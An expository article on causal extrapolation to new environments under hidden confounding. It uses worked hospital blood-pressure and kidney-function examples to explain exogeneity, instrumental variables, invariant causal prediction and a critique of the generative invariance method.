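# Causal extrapolation to new environments without assuming exogenous variables

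## What is an exogenous variable, and why do predictions in new environments rely on one?

Causal extrapolation uses causal assumptions to predict an outcome in a setting whose data follow a different distribution from the training data. People face this problem whenever they fit a model in some hospitals, years or markets and apply it in another. Each such setting is an *environment*, and the new one is the *target environment*. The model's inputs are the *covariates* (X), and the outcome is the *response* (Y). If unobserved causes influence both X and Y, they produce part of the association between them in the training data, and that part may differ in other environments.

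Most causal methods handle the hidden causes by assuming that an observed variable is *exogenous*, which here means unrelated to them. The word comes from economics. In a simple model of supply and demand, consumers' tastes are exogenous because they are set outside the model, and the price is endogenous because the model determines it. Statisticians use both terms more narrowly, to describe how a variable relates to the noise in one particular equation.

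### An example with hospitals

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, predict the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter waste from the blood, from systolic blood pressure. Their patients come from different hospitals in a trial called SPRINT. Take the same two variables with invented numbers, and suppose that in every hospital kidney function arises as

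Y = 98 + βX + ε, with β = −0.2.

This is a *structural equation*, meaning it still holds when a doctor changes a patient's blood pressure with a drug. The *causal coefficient* β is the change in the response when an intervention raises the covariate by one unit. Here, raising blood pressure by 10 mmHg lowers eGFR by 2 points. The *noise term* ε collects everything else that affects the kidneys and averages zero. Jakobsen (2021) points out in *Causality and Generalizability* that an ordinary regression equation can look exactly the same. But a regression equation describes only the data as they were collected. Reading it causally requires an extra assumption that observational data alone cannot refute.

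Now suppose that a salty diet raises blood pressure and also harms the kidneys in another way, and that nobody recorded what the patients ate. Diet is then a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved variable that influences both the covariate and the response. Patients with high blood pressure tend to have a low ε, because many of them eat a lot of salt. The covariance between the covariate and the noise term, called the *confounding covariance* K, is therefore negative; say K = −60. This makes blood pressure *endogenous*, meaning correlated with the noise term. A covariate can also be endogenous because the response affects it, as when damaged kidneys raise blood pressure, or because it is measured with error.

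Blood pressure would be exogenous only if ε averaged zero at every level of blood pressure. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, write this condition as E[ε | X] = 0. They give E[εX] = 0 as the minimum version, which is equivalent to K = 0 when ε has mean zero.

### What least squares estimates

Ordinary least squares fits the line with the smallest average squared error. With one covariate and unlimited data its slope is

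Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = Cov(X, 98 + βX + ε) / Var(X) = β + K / Var(X).

If blood pressure in hospital A has a variance of 200, the regression slope is −0.2 − 60/200 = −0.5, which is two and a half times the causal effect of −0.2. Data from more patients would not remove the extra −0.3, because it is present in the full population.

The extra term also depends on the environment. In a hospital with the same β and the same K but a variance of 300, the slope would be −0.4. In Fan and colleagues' general formula, the best linear predictor in each environment equals the causal coefficients plus a term that comes from the covariance between the covariates and the noise. They illustrate the danger with a classifier that tells cows from camels by the colour of the background. Grass and sand help it classify photographs from the internet, but not animals on a farm that keeps both on the same ground.

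In general, no analysis of the data from hospital A can separate the two parts of the slope. If ε has a variance of 100 and all variables are normally distributed, a second model with β = −0.5, no confounding and a noise variance of 82 would produce exactly the same joint distribution of blood pressure and eGFR. β is therefore not *identified*, meaning that the distribution of the observed data, under the stated assumptions, does not determine it uniquely. Jakobsen constructs a similar pair of linear models with the same causal graph and observable distribution but different causal effects.

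None of this matters for prediction inside hospital A. Least squares has a mean squared error of 82 there. A line with the true causal slope through the same averages has an error of 100, because it doesn't use the association between blood pressure and diet. García Meixide and Ríos Insua make the general point that if the training and target distributions are the same, the biased regression predicts at least as well as the causal coefficient, by the definition of least squares.

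The regression line predicts better in hospital A, but the causal line predicts better once the covariate shifts far enough. Mean blood pressure in hospital A is 140 and mean eGFR is 70. Suppose patients in hospital C all have blood pressure 20 mmHg higher for some reason unrelated to diet, with everything else equal. Their true mean eGFR is 66. The regression line from hospital A predicts 60, and its mean squared error rises from 82 to 118, while the causal line's error stays at 100. The two errors are equal at a shift of about 14 mmHg, which is one standard deviation of blood pressure in hospital A. Beyond that, the regression's error grows without limit, with the square of the shift.

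This is the main reason why people who want robust predictions look for causal coefficients. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states this as a worst-case result. It covers all environments that may change the covariates by any amount but neither act directly on the response nor alter the mechanism that links the two. Over this class, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case squared error of any linear predictor. However, it adds 18 points of squared error in hospital A, which makes it a poor choice if hospital C turns out to resemble hospital A. Anchor regression, a method for shifts of limited size, gives a line between the two, and generative invariance is meant to avoid the choice by estimating both β and K.

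### Instruments

To learn β despite the hidden confounder, we need something that changes blood pressure without changing diet. An *instrument* is a variable that does this. It must change the covariates, be unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affect the response only through the covariates. Jakobsen calls the first requirement relevance and the other two together exogeneity.

The hospital itself may serve. Suppose that hospital B treats high blood pressure more aggressively than hospital A, and that its patients are otherwise alike, diet included. Then the mean of ε is the same in both hospitals and cancels when one subtracts one average from the other:

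β = (mean response in B − mean response in A) / (mean covariate in B − mean covariate in A).

With a mean eGFR of 72 and a mean pressure of 130 in hospital B, this gives the causal coefficient, (72 − 70) / (130 − 140) = −0.2, without any measurement of salt.

*Two-stage least squares* extends the calculation to several instruments and covariates. The first stage regresses the covariate on the instrument, so the prediction for each patient here is the hospital's mean, 140 or 130. The second stage regresses the response on those predictions. The fitted line passes through (140, 70) and (130, 72), so its slope is again −0.2. There must be at least as many instruments as covariates, and the instruments must move the covariates in sufficiently different directions. Labels for two hospitals count as one instrument, so adding body mass index as a second covariate would require a third hospital.

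The estimate of β is more sensitive to chance error when the instrument is weak. If chance shifts the difference in mean eGFR by one point, the estimate changes by 0.1 when the mean pressures differ by 10 mmHg, but by 1.0 when they differ by only 1 mmHg.

A failure of exogeneity is worse, because a larger sample does not fix it. If the people around hospital B eat less salt, so that their ε averages 3 points higher, mean eGFR in hospital B becomes 75 and the formula returns −0.5. The instrument and the naive regression then give the same wrong estimate.

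The formula also needs the mean response from both groups. If a hospital supplies blood pressures but no kidney tests, one of the four averages is missing.

### Invariance across environments

Another approach starts from what stays constant across environments. If hospitals differ in their patients' blood pressure but kidneys work the same way everywhere, then the distribution of eGFR *given* its direct causes should be the same in every hospital. Bühlmann traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced *invariant causal prediction*, which works in the other direction, using constancy to find the causes.

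The method tests, for each possible subset of covariates, whether the distribution of the response given that subset is the same in all observed environments. It then keeps only the covariates that appear in every subset that passed. If we ignore diet for now, nothing confounds the hospitals. We add haemoglobin, which falls as a consequence of kidney disease, as a covariate, and we assume that hospital B treats this anaemia more readily than hospital A. The empty subset fails because mean eGFR differs between the hospitals. Any subset with haemoglobin also fails, because a given haemoglobin value corresponds to different kidney function in the two hospitals. The only subset that passes is the one containing just blood pressure, so the method returns blood pressure.

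If the tests are valid at level α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every returned covariate is a direct cause of the response. This guarantee covers only false discoveries, so the method can still miss direct causes. If the hospitals barely differ, the empty subset also passes the test and the method returns nothing. Bühlmann reports an application to the expression levels of 6,170 genes, measured in 160 samples of unaltered yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene. The method found only 8 significant causal links, 6 of which were true strong effects.

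The central premise fails once salt is back in the example as a hidden confounder. The regression line in hospital A is 140 − 0.5X, and in hospital B, with the same variance and the same K, it is 137 − 0.5X. At a blood pressure of 135, the expected eGFR is 72.5 in hospital A and 69.5 in hospital B, although blood pressure is a direct cause with the same effect in both. This is because treatment has lowered everyone's pressure in hospital B, so a patient there with a pressure of 135 is more likely to eat a lot of salt than a patient with the same reading in hospital A. Invariant causal prediction would therefore reject the true cause. Bühlmann notes a weaker guarantee under the additional assumption that independences in the data reflect the causal graph, which is that the returned covariates are still, with the same probability, direct or indirect causes. To recover the coefficient itself,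 he uses the environments as instruments. The remainder Y − βX has the same distribution in both hospitals, even though the distribution of Y given X differs.

### Four assumptions under one name

Invariant causal prediction and the instrument formula each rely on an assumption called exogeneity or independence, but the two assumptions differ. Four versions of such assumptions recur in the literature.

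| Assumption | Content | What would break it in the hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exogenous covariates | Blood pressure is unrelated to the noise term of eGFR | Salt raises blood pressure and harms the kidneys directly |
| Exogenous environment label or instrument | The hospital label is unrelated to that noise term and affects eGFR only through blood pressure | People near hospital B eat less salt |
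| Mutually independent noise terms | Every variable in the model has its own noise term, and these are all independent of one another | The model omits salt, which then enters the noise of both blood pressure and eGFR |
| Separately changeable mechanisms | One part of the process that generates the data can change while the other parts stay as they were | A drug lowers blood pressure and also alters how the kidneys react to it |

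A method can drop one of these and keep another. Instrumental-variable analysis drops exogenous covariates but depends entirely on an exogenous instrument. It can also keep mutually independent noise terms. In Jakobsen's version, the hidden confounder is a variable in the model with its own noise term, and blood pressure becomes endogenous only when one treats the confounder as part of the response's noise. Invariant causal prediction requires the response's noise to be independent of the response's direct causes, but it does not require all the noise terms to be mutually independent, which Bühlmann treats as a special case. The covariates may therefore share hidden causes, as long as those causes affect the response only through the covariates. Generative invariance allows endogenous covariates, but its model makes the noise term independent of the environment label, so "without exogeneity"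 refers to the covariates.

Assuming that mechanisms can be changed separately is a different kind of assumption, because it concerns the parts of a process rather than the correlation between two measured quantities. Jakobsen describes these mechanisms as modules that do not inform or influence each other, and this assumption gives an intervention on one variable a definite meaning. It can hold with or without confounding. For example, a hospital can change its prescriptions without changing how the kidneys respond to blood pressure, whatever its patients eat. *A theory of independent mechanisms for extrapolation in generative models* (2020) applies the idea to models that produce new data.

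Usage is even looser in machine learning. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) uses "exogeneity" for any of three conditional or unconditional independence statements, depending on the assumed causal graph. Readers therefore have to check which variable is exogenous, and with respect to what.

### What is known about the target environment

Methods also differ in how much data from the target environment they can use. In *domain adaptation* without labels, the analyst has *unlabelled target data*, meaning covariates from the target environment without their responses. For example, hospital C sends its patients' blood pressures, and the analyst must predict their kidney function. García Meixide and Ríos Insua work in this setting. In their SPRINT illustration, they train on blood pressure and eGFR from hospitals 48 and 22, and use only blood pressure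 from hospital 15.

In *domain generalisation*, the analyst has no data from the target environment. Yuan (2021), in *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, defines the aim as using several source environments to learn a model that works in unseen ones, and proposes a two-stage method that uses the inputs of one environment as instruments for those of another. Without target data, the analyst cannot tell which of many possible environments the model will face, so Bühlmann asks for good performance in the worst of them.

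Blood pressures from hospital C remove part of that uncertainty. They show that the mean there is 160 and how widely the readings spread, so a method can fit its predictions to this shift and doesn't have to guard against others. This requires readings from a group of patients, because one new patient's reading shows almost nothing about the distribution. The readings also don't show whether salt has the same effect on blood pressure and kidneys in hospital C as in hospital A. If K has changed, no number of blood-pressure readings without kidney tests will show by how much, so a method that uses K has to assume how much.

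## What is the best prediction when covariates shift but confounding stays the same?

The simplest assumption is that K doesn't change between environments. The structural equation Y = βX + ε then holds in both the training and the target environment, where ε has mean zero, variance σ², and covariance K with X. Only the distribution of X differs. We assume for now that the analyst has the correct β and K from the training data, since estimating them is a separate problem.

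### The best line in the target environment

Let m and v be the mean and variance of the covariate in the target environment. If we had target responses, we could run least squares there. The slope would be β + K/v, by the same calculation as in hospital A, and the line would pass through the averages, m and βm. Rearranged, that line is

prediction = βx + (K / v)(x − m).

We get β and K from training data and m and v from unlabelled target data, so we can compute the line without any target responses. If the structural equation has an intercept, such as the 98 in the kidney example, we add it.

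The first term is the part of the response that the covariate produces. The second is the average noise among people whose covariate is x. In the kidney example, K is negative, so the second term lowers the predicted eGFR of someone with unusually high blood pressure to account for salt. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, also describe the sum as the structural function plus the conditional mean of the residuals.

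The correction for salt should use the target's mean m and variance v. A reading of 160 is average in hospital C, so it is not evidence of a salty diet there. Hospital A's regression line would still subtract 6 points of eGFR for salt, because 160 is 20 mmHg above the average in hospital A. If readings vary more in the target for reasons unrelated to diet, a reading 10 mmHg above average is weaker evidence of salt, and dividing by the larger v shrinks the correction.

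For hospital C, where the variance is 200, as in hospital A, the formula gives 98 − 0.2x − 0.3(x − 160). A patient with a pressure of 170 has a predicted eGFR of 61, compared with 55 from hospital A's regression line and 64 from the causal line. The formula's mean squared error is 82, the same as that of least squares in hospital A. In hospital C, the error is 118 for hospital A's regression line and 100 for the causal line.

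### How the errors compare

The error of the causal line βx is ε, so its mean squared error is σ² in every environment where the noise is unchanged. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, prove the stronger result that under additive shifts the whole distribution of the residual stays the same, however large the shift. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also finds that the causal coefficient has constant prediction risk in an additive-shift model with hidden confounding.

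But a constant error isn't the smallest error. The formula's mean squared error is

σ² − K²/v,

which is below σ² whenever there is any confounding. The causal line ignores the association between the covariate and the noise, and K²/v is the price of ignoring it.

The regression line from the training data does use that association, but with the training mean and variance. If w is the training variance and d is the difference between the target and training means, its mean squared error in the target is

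σ² − 2K²/w + (K/w)²(v + d²).

The last term grows with both the spread of the target covariates and the shift in their mean. Least squares predicts better than the causal line only when v + d² is less than 2w. For hospitals with equal variances, this gives the earlier threshold of 14 mmHg.

For an example with smaller numbers, let β = 1, K = 1 and σ² = 2. Suppose the training covariates have mean 2 and variance 1, and the target covariates have mean 5 and variance 4.

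| Predictor | Line in the shifted target | Error in the shifted target | Error if the target equals training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares from training | 2x − 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Causal coefficient | x | 2 | 2 |
| Formula | x + 0.25(x − 5) | 1.75 | 1 |

At the target covariate mean of 5, the training regression predicts 8, but the true average outcome is 5. This gap of 3 accounts for 9 of the regression's 13 points of mean squared error. The remaining 4 points would be 1.75 if the regression's slope were not too steep.

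*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes least squares and the causal coefficient as the two ends of a spectrum, with each estimator optimal for a different class of environments. Anchor regression is a compromise between the two, but the formula is not. In the kidney example, the least squares line and the causal line both pass through hospital A's averages, 140 and 70, and so does any line between them. The formula's line passes through hospital C's averages, 160 and 66. The analyst can move the line there only because hospital C has sent its blood pressures.

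The formula's gain over the causal coefficient depends on K²/v, not on the shift in the mean. In the small example, the gain is 0.25 out of 2, or an eighth. If the target variance were 100 instead of 4, the gain would be only 0.01, and the causal coefficient alone would predict almost as well.

The gain can also be very large. In a simulation, García Meixide and Ríos Insua set β = 1 and K = −0.25 and moved the covariate by 3 in the target. Their parameters imply a covariate variance v of 0.0725 and a noise variance of 1.01. K/v is then about −3.4, so the best line through the target data has a slope of about −2.4, even though raising X by intervention would raise Y. The causal line slopes upward, which is the wrong direction for prediction. The least-squares line also slopes upward, at 0.94, because they fitted every method without an intercept. On these parameters, the formula reduces the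 mean squared error from 1.01 for the causal line to about 0.15.

### From a line to a generator

A line gives one number per patient. A hospital may also want to know how far the true value could lie from that number, or what share of its patients fall below some level of kidney function. For this purpose García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Under Hidden Confounding*, which is a later version of their generative invariance paper, define a *generator*, a function that turns a covariate and a random draw into an artificial noise term:

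g(x, ξ) = (K / v)(x − m) + ξ √(σ² − K²/v).

Here ξ is a random number with mean zero and variance one, drawn independently of the covariate. The generated response is βx + g(x, ξ).

The artificial noise matches the real noise in three respects:

- **Its mean is zero**, because x − m and ξ both average zero.
- **Its variance is σ².** The first term contributes K²/v, and the second contributes the remaining σ² − K²/v.
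- **Its covariance with the covariate is K.** The first term has covariance (K/v) × v = K with the covariate, and the random draw adds nothing.

These properties hold for any distribution with the right means and variances. If the covariate and response are jointly normal in the target, the generated pairs have the same distribution as the unobserved real pairs, because means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution.

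In the small example, the generated response is x + 0.25(x − 5) + 1.32ξ. For a unit with x = 7, this gives a mean of 7.5 and a 95% range from 4.9 to 10.1. A generator built from the training regression would give a range from 10.0 to 14.0, which barely overlaps the first. Adding independent noise with variance 2 to the causal line would also be wrong, because the responses would have an overall variance of 6. The true variance is 8 because the covariate and the noise are positively correlated.

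The random draw ξ is useful for simulating a population, but a point prediction should omit it. The error in a generated response combines its own unpredictable part with that of the true response, so its mean squared error is 2 × 1.75 = 3.5, higher than the causal line's.

Without normality, the formula still gives the best linear predictor, but a nonlinear one may do much better. Suppose the target consists of two clinics of equal size. The first has the same covariates as the training data, and the second has covariates 6 units higher for reasons unrelated to the noise. K is still 1 in the combined target, which has mean 5 and variance 10, so the formula's error is 1.9. But the covariates form two separate clusters, around 2 and 8, and assigning each unit to the nearer cluster and applying the formula within it reduces the error to about 1.05. The generator doesn't reproduce the clusters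 either, because it produces one cloud around one line where the real data form two.

With several covariates, K becomes a vector with one covariance per covariate, and the target's covariance matrix Σ replaces the variance v:

βᵀx + KᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) + ξ √(σ² − KᵀΣ⁻¹K).

The inverse matrix prevents double counting. If two covariates rise together and both reflect the same salty diet, the second high reading adds little to the evidence from the first.

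### Why the method needs a group of target patients

With a single target reading, the sample mean equals the reading and the sample variance is zero, so the analyst can't compute the correction. García Meixide and Ríos Insua note that the best one can do then is multiply the estimated causal coefficient by the reading. They think this is why methods for single predictions use deliberately biased coefficients.

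With one covariate, a modest group of patients is enough. If the covariate is normally distributed and β and K are exact, estimating m and v from n readings adds roughly 3K²/(nv) to the mean squared error. With thirty readings, the added error is about a tenth of the formula's advantage over the causal line. More covariates require more patients, because the analyst must estimate and invert a covariance matrix.

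### Which shifts leave K unchanged

The assumption of a constant K comes from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who call it *inner-product invariance*. They define it to mean that the average product of each covariate with the remainder Y − βX is the same in all environments. This average product equals K when the noise has mean zero.

They show that *additive shifts* satisfy it. Suppose the target covariate equals the original covariate plus some quantity D that is uncorrelated with the noise. Then

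Cov(X + D, ε) = Cov(X, ε) + Cov(D, ε) = K + 0.

D can be arbitrarily large, and it may be the same for everyone, which moves the mean, or vary from person to person, which widens the spread. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also include the case where the hidden confounder affects the covariate as before but the unrelated part of the covariate becomes more or less variable. K is unchanged in this case too, and the spread can be narrower in the target, which adding an independent quantity can't produce.

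Measurement error doesn't necessarily break the assumption. If a blood-pressure cuff has a random error with variance 50, the covariance between the measured pressure and the noise term is −50 instead of −60, because part of the cuff's error ends up in the noise term. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the covariance stays constant across environments as long as the error in the covariates has the same distribution in all of them, but it changes if hospital C buys better cuffs.

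If one unit of a hidden confounder H adds a to the covariate and c directly to the response, and H is the only source of confounding, then K = a × c × Var(H). In the hospital example, K stays constant if salt's effects on blood pressure and the kidneys stay the same and salt intake varies as much from patient to patient as before. Rothenhäusler and colleagues loosely describe this requirement as an absence of interaction between environment and confounding.

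García Meixide and Ríos Insua point out that their method doesn't assume additive shifts, which are only a special case of a constant K. This is algebraically correct, since the effect of salt on blood pressure could double while its effect on the kidneys halved, and K would stay the same. But it is hard to see why a real change would balance out like this, so in practice, arguing for a constant K will usually mean arguing that the shift is additive and unrelated to the noise.

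*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies "confounded additive shifts", which violate the second half of that condition. In the target, a hidden variable enters both the covariates and the response's noise, so the term added to the covariates is correlated with the noise. Cov(D, ε) is then no longer zero, and K changes.

### Does it work under arbitrary interventions?

García Meixide and Ríos Insua claim in the abstract of *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Under Hidden Confounding* that their approach matches test distributions "uniformly across arbitrary interventions". This claim is too strong because their setup assumes a constant K, and many interventions change K.

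In the simplest case, an experimenter assigns everyone's covariate or draws it at random, so the hidden confounder no longer influences it and K is zero. In the paper, setting K = 0 in the generator gives the distribution under such an intervention. An analyst who keeps the training value of K will then correct for an association that no longer exists.

Doubling the covariate also breaks the assumption. If everything that affects the covariate has twice the effect on it, X becomes 2X and its covariance with ε changes from K to 2K. β stays the same, so the covariate's contribution to the response also doubles, whereas a change of units would halve β and leave that contribution unchanged.

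A third case, probably the most relevant to hospitals, is when doctors treat to a fixed target and so lower high readings more than moderate ones. As García Meixide and Ríos Insua explain, SPRINT compared two such policies, with targets below 120 and below 140 mmHg. Suppose treatment halves each patient's distance from a fixed value. The size of the change then depends on the patient's original pressure, which is correlated with diet, and K falls by half.

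The table shows each change applied to the small example, where the training covariates have mean 2 and variance 1. The last four columns give mean squared errors.

| Change to the covariate | K in the target | Least squares from training | Causal coefficient | Formula with K = 1 | Formula with the target's K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 3 for everyone | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add an independent quantity with mean 3, variance 3 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
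| Assign at random with mean 5, variance 4 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Double it | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Halve its distance from 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under random assignment, the formula's error is higher than the causal line's by K²/v, the same amount by which it would have been lower if K had stayed constant. In general, if the covariance in the target is K′, the formula's error is σ² − 2KK′/v + K²/v, while the causal line's is σ². The formula therefore predicts better than the causal line only if K′ has the same sign as K and is more than half as large. This condition still holds if confounding increases, or if it decreases by less than half.

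When treatment halves the distances, the formula and the causal line predict equally well, and the old regression line predicts better than both. Halving the covariate also halves K, its covariance with the noise, so the right correction is twice as strong as the training regression's. The formula makes a correction four times as strong because it divides the old K by the new variance, which is a quarter of the old one.

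The generator also uses σ², so a constant K isn't sufficient. Suppose extra noise unrelated to the covariate raises σ² from 2 to 3 in the target. The point predictions are still the best linear ones, but the generated 95% ranges cover only about 88% of normally distributed responses. The change in σ² can't be detected from the covariates alone.

### The limit on K

Covariates can sometimes show that K must have changed. The generator takes the square root of σ² − K²/v, which has to be positive:

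K²/v < σ².

For one covariate, this means that its correlation with the noise must lie strictly between −1 and 1. For several covariates, the condition is KᵀΣ⁻¹K < σ², which makes the joint covariance matrix of the covariates and the noise positive definite and confines K to the inside of an ellipsoid. García Meixide and Ríos Insua first called it the "causal ellipsoid condition" and later the "causal Mahalanobis condition".

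In the small example, K = 1 and σ² = 2, so the target covariate variance v must exceed 0.5. As v falls towards 0.5, the formula's slope rises towards 3 and its predicted error falls towards zero. If v is 0.25, as in the last row of the table, K can't still be 1 unless the noise variance has also risen. An analyst could detect this without seeing any target responses.

However, the check misses many failures. If doctors halve the distances in hospital A, where K = −60 and σ² = 100, the variance falls from 200 to 50 and K²/v is 72. The condition still holds, although K has fallen to −30. It would also hold under random assignment with the original variance of 200, where K²/v would be 18, even though the true K would be zero.

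With several covariates, the condition can fail even if each covariate varies as much as before. Suppose two covariates have variance 1 each, K = (0.5, −0.5) and σ² = 2. If the covariates are uncorrelated in the target, KᵀΣ⁻¹K is 0.5 and the condition holds, but if their correlation is 0.9, KᵀΣ⁻¹K is 5 and the condition fails. The noise is associated with the difference between the two covariates, which then varies too little in the target to have the same covariance with the noise as in training.

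## Where do the estimates come from, and is exogeneity really dropped?

The formula for the target environment needs β and K, and generative invariance gets both from a single regression on the training data. Let μ_z be the mean of the covariates in training environment z. The method averages the squared error

[Y − bᵀX − cᵀ(X − μ_z)]²

within each environment, adds up the averages, and picks the coefficients b and c that make the total smallest. The coefficient b is the estimate of β. With one covariate, c estimates K divided by the covariate's variance, so multiplying c by that variance gives K. With several covariates, one multiplies c by the average of the environments' covariance matrices.

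In the kidney example, the regression also needs an intercept, a. Mean blood pressure is 140 in hospital A and 130 in hospital B, mean eGFR is 70 and 72, and the regression slope inside each hospital is −0.5. The term X − μ_z is zero at a hospital's own mean, so the means alone determine a and b. They give the same line as the instrument formula, with b = −0.2 and a = 98. Inside a hospital, a higher reading raises X and X − μ_z by the same amount, so the slope there is b + c. Therefore c = −0.3 and K = −0.3 × 200 = −60, which are the true values.

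This works only because the regression subtracts each hospital's own mean. If we subtracted the mean of all patients instead, X and X − μ would differ by the same constant for everyone, so a regression with an intercept could estimate b + c but not b and c separately.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua also give the solution in closed form:

β̂ = (MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀY and K̂ = Xᵀ(Y − Xβ̂) / n.

X and Y hold the data of all n patients, one per row. M is X with each patient's covariates replaced by their averages in that patient's environment. So β̂ comes from regressing the response on the environment means, and K̂ is the average product of each covariate with the part of the response that β̂ leaves unexplained.

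### An old regression with a different reading

Econometricians know this regression well. In 1978 the economist Yair Mundlak, writing about data with repeated observations of the same units, added each unit's mean covariates to an ordinary regression. For the two hospitals, his version is

98 − 0.5X + 0.3μ_z,

which gives exactly the same predictions as the regression above. The coefficient of X is now the slope within hospitals, −0.5. The coefficient of μ_z is the slope between hospitals minus the slope within them, −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

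Panel-data analysts usually take the within slope in Mundlak's regression as causal, whereas generative invariance takes the between slope as causal. Analysts typically worry about hidden causes that differ between units but stay constant within each unit, such as the quality of a firm's management, so comparisons within a unit remove the confounding. García Meixide and Ríos Insua instead assume that the hidden causes vary from patient to patient inside each hospital but have the same average in every hospital, so comparisons between hospitals remove it.

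Both readings fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on what one believes about salt. If everyone near a hospital ate the same amount of salt, but the amount differed between hospitals, −0.5 would be the causal effect in this example and −0.2 the confounded one.

### How many environments does the method need?

To see when the regression recovers β, we can set its derivatives to zero. Subtracting the equation for c from the equation for b leaves one that contains only averages:

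Σ_z μ_z (mean response in z − bᵀμ_z) = 0.

If the noise averages zero in every environment, the mean response in z is βᵀμ_z, and the equation becomes

(Σ_z μ_z μ_zᵀ)(β − b) = 0.

When the matrix in the first bracket has an inverse, the only solution is b = β, and K then follows from c. The matrix has an inverse exactly when the environments' mean covariate vectors μ_z *span* the p-dimensional covariate space, meaning that every point in that space is a weighted combination of them. Spanning is therefore enough to identify β and K, which is García Meixide and Ríos Insua's identification theorem.

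An intercept counts as an extra covariate that always equals 1. A model with p covariates and an intercept therefore needs at least p + 1 environments, and their means must differ in enough directions. If the covariates are blood pressure and body mass index, the model needs at least three hospitals, and three may not be enough. Suppose the hospitals' means are (140, 28), (130, 27) and (120, 26). These means differ in only one direction. Every difference of 10 mmHg comes with a difference of one unit of body mass index, so comparing these hospitals cannot separate the two effects.

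In their main application to the SPRINT trial, García Meixide and Ríos Insua predicted cardiovascular risk from age, blood pressure and body mass index, plus an intercept, so they needed four hospitals at a time. The 19 training hospitals gave 3,876 possible sets of four. For each set, they put the four mean vectors into a matrix, with a 1 in each vector for the intercept, and computed the determinant. A determinant of zero would mean the vectors don't span the space, so they preferred the sets with the largest determinants.

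A ranking like this is more useful than a yes-or-no check. Sample averages contain chance error, so with continuous measurements they almost always span the space, even if the true means are identical. In that case the estimate exists but is mostly noise.

The abstract of their 2025 version describes the identifying assumption as "empirically verifiable". This is true of the span condition, which involves only observed covariates and corresponds to what Jakobsen calls relevance. The proof also assumes that the noise has mean zero in every environment, and checking the span condition doesn't test this.

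### One environment and the missing intercept

García Meixide and Ríos Insua list it as an advantage that with a single covariate the method doesn't need data from several environments. Their theorem allows this if the model has no intercept and the covariate's mean isn't zero. The estimate is then

β̂ = mean response / mean covariate.

This is the slope of the line from the origin to the point of averages. The two-hospital formula gives the same slope if we imagine a second hospital where the mean covariate and the mean response are both zero.

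The imaginary hospital is informative only if the true line passes through the origin. Suppose the true intercept is 1, β = 1 and the mean covariate is 2. The mean response is then 3, so the estimate is 3/2 = 1.5 instead of 1. More data from the same environment would not correct this error.

The estimate also depends on where the covariate's scale has its zero. If we add 10 to every covariate value, β is still 1, but the estimate falls to 3/12 = 0.25. If we subtract 1, it rises to 3. If we subtract 2, the mean covariate is zero and there is no estimate. A degree Celsius and a kelvin are the same size, so a causal effect per degree should be the same on both scales, but this formula would give different estimates.

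The formula gives 70/140 = +0.5 for hospital A alone, while the true effect is −0.2. The estimate has the wrong sign because the formula assumes that average eGFR is zero when blood pressure is zero.

The mistake can't be detected from the training data, because the error in the estimate of K offsets it. In the small example from the previous section, K = 1 and the training covariate has mean 2 and variance 1. If we add an intercept of 1, the method returns β̂ = 1.5 and K̂ = 0.5. The slope in the training environment is then 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same as the correct 1 + 1, so the fitted line is exactly right there. In the target environment, where the covariate has mean 5 and variance 4, the predicted mean response is 7.5 instead of 6. The mean squared error is 4.56, compared with 1.75 for the correct formula and 2 for the causal line.

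García Meixide and Ríos Insua state the condition in their theorem and add that a model with an intercept needs two environments with different covariate means. But they omit the condition from their list of contributions and their conclusion. A line through the origin is plausible for some quantities, such as the change in blood pressure caused by a dose of a drug. Most pairs of medical measurements need an intercept, so a single environment doesn't identify β for them.

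### The estimator is two-stage least squares

Long, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Hidden Confounding using Instrumental Variables and Environments*, write two-stage least squares as

β̂ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀY,

where X̂ contains the first-stage predictions of the covariates. With environment labels as instruments, these predictions are the environment averages, so X̂ is the same matrix as M, and the formula is the same as the one for generative invariance.

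García Meixide and Ríos Insua's estimator is identical to two-stage least squares with environment labels as instruments, for any number of covariates and environments, as long as both models include an intercept or both leave it out. They write only that it "resembles" two-stage least squares. The new part of generative invariance, as they also say, is K̂ and its use in the target environment, and they describe the use of K as the key contribution.

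Because the estimator is so familiar, we can check its theory against standard results. With one covariate, one environment of n patients and no intercept, the mean response equals β times the mean covariate plus the mean noise. The error of β̂ is therefore the mean noise divided by the mean covariate, and its variance in large samples is

σ² / (nμ²).

The general formula of García Meixide and Ríos Insua gives (σ² − 2βK + β²v) / (nμ²) for this case, where v is the variance of the covariate. This can't be right, because when there is almost no noise, Y is almost exactly βX and the ratio of the averages is almost exactly β in every sample, yet the formula still gives a variance of β²v / (nμ²). In the small example without an intercept, where β = K = v = 1 and σ² = 2, the formula gives half the correct variance, so nominal 95% confidence intervals would contain β only about 83% of the time.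 The error doesn't affect the estimate, and the ordinary standard errors for two-stage least squares avoid it.

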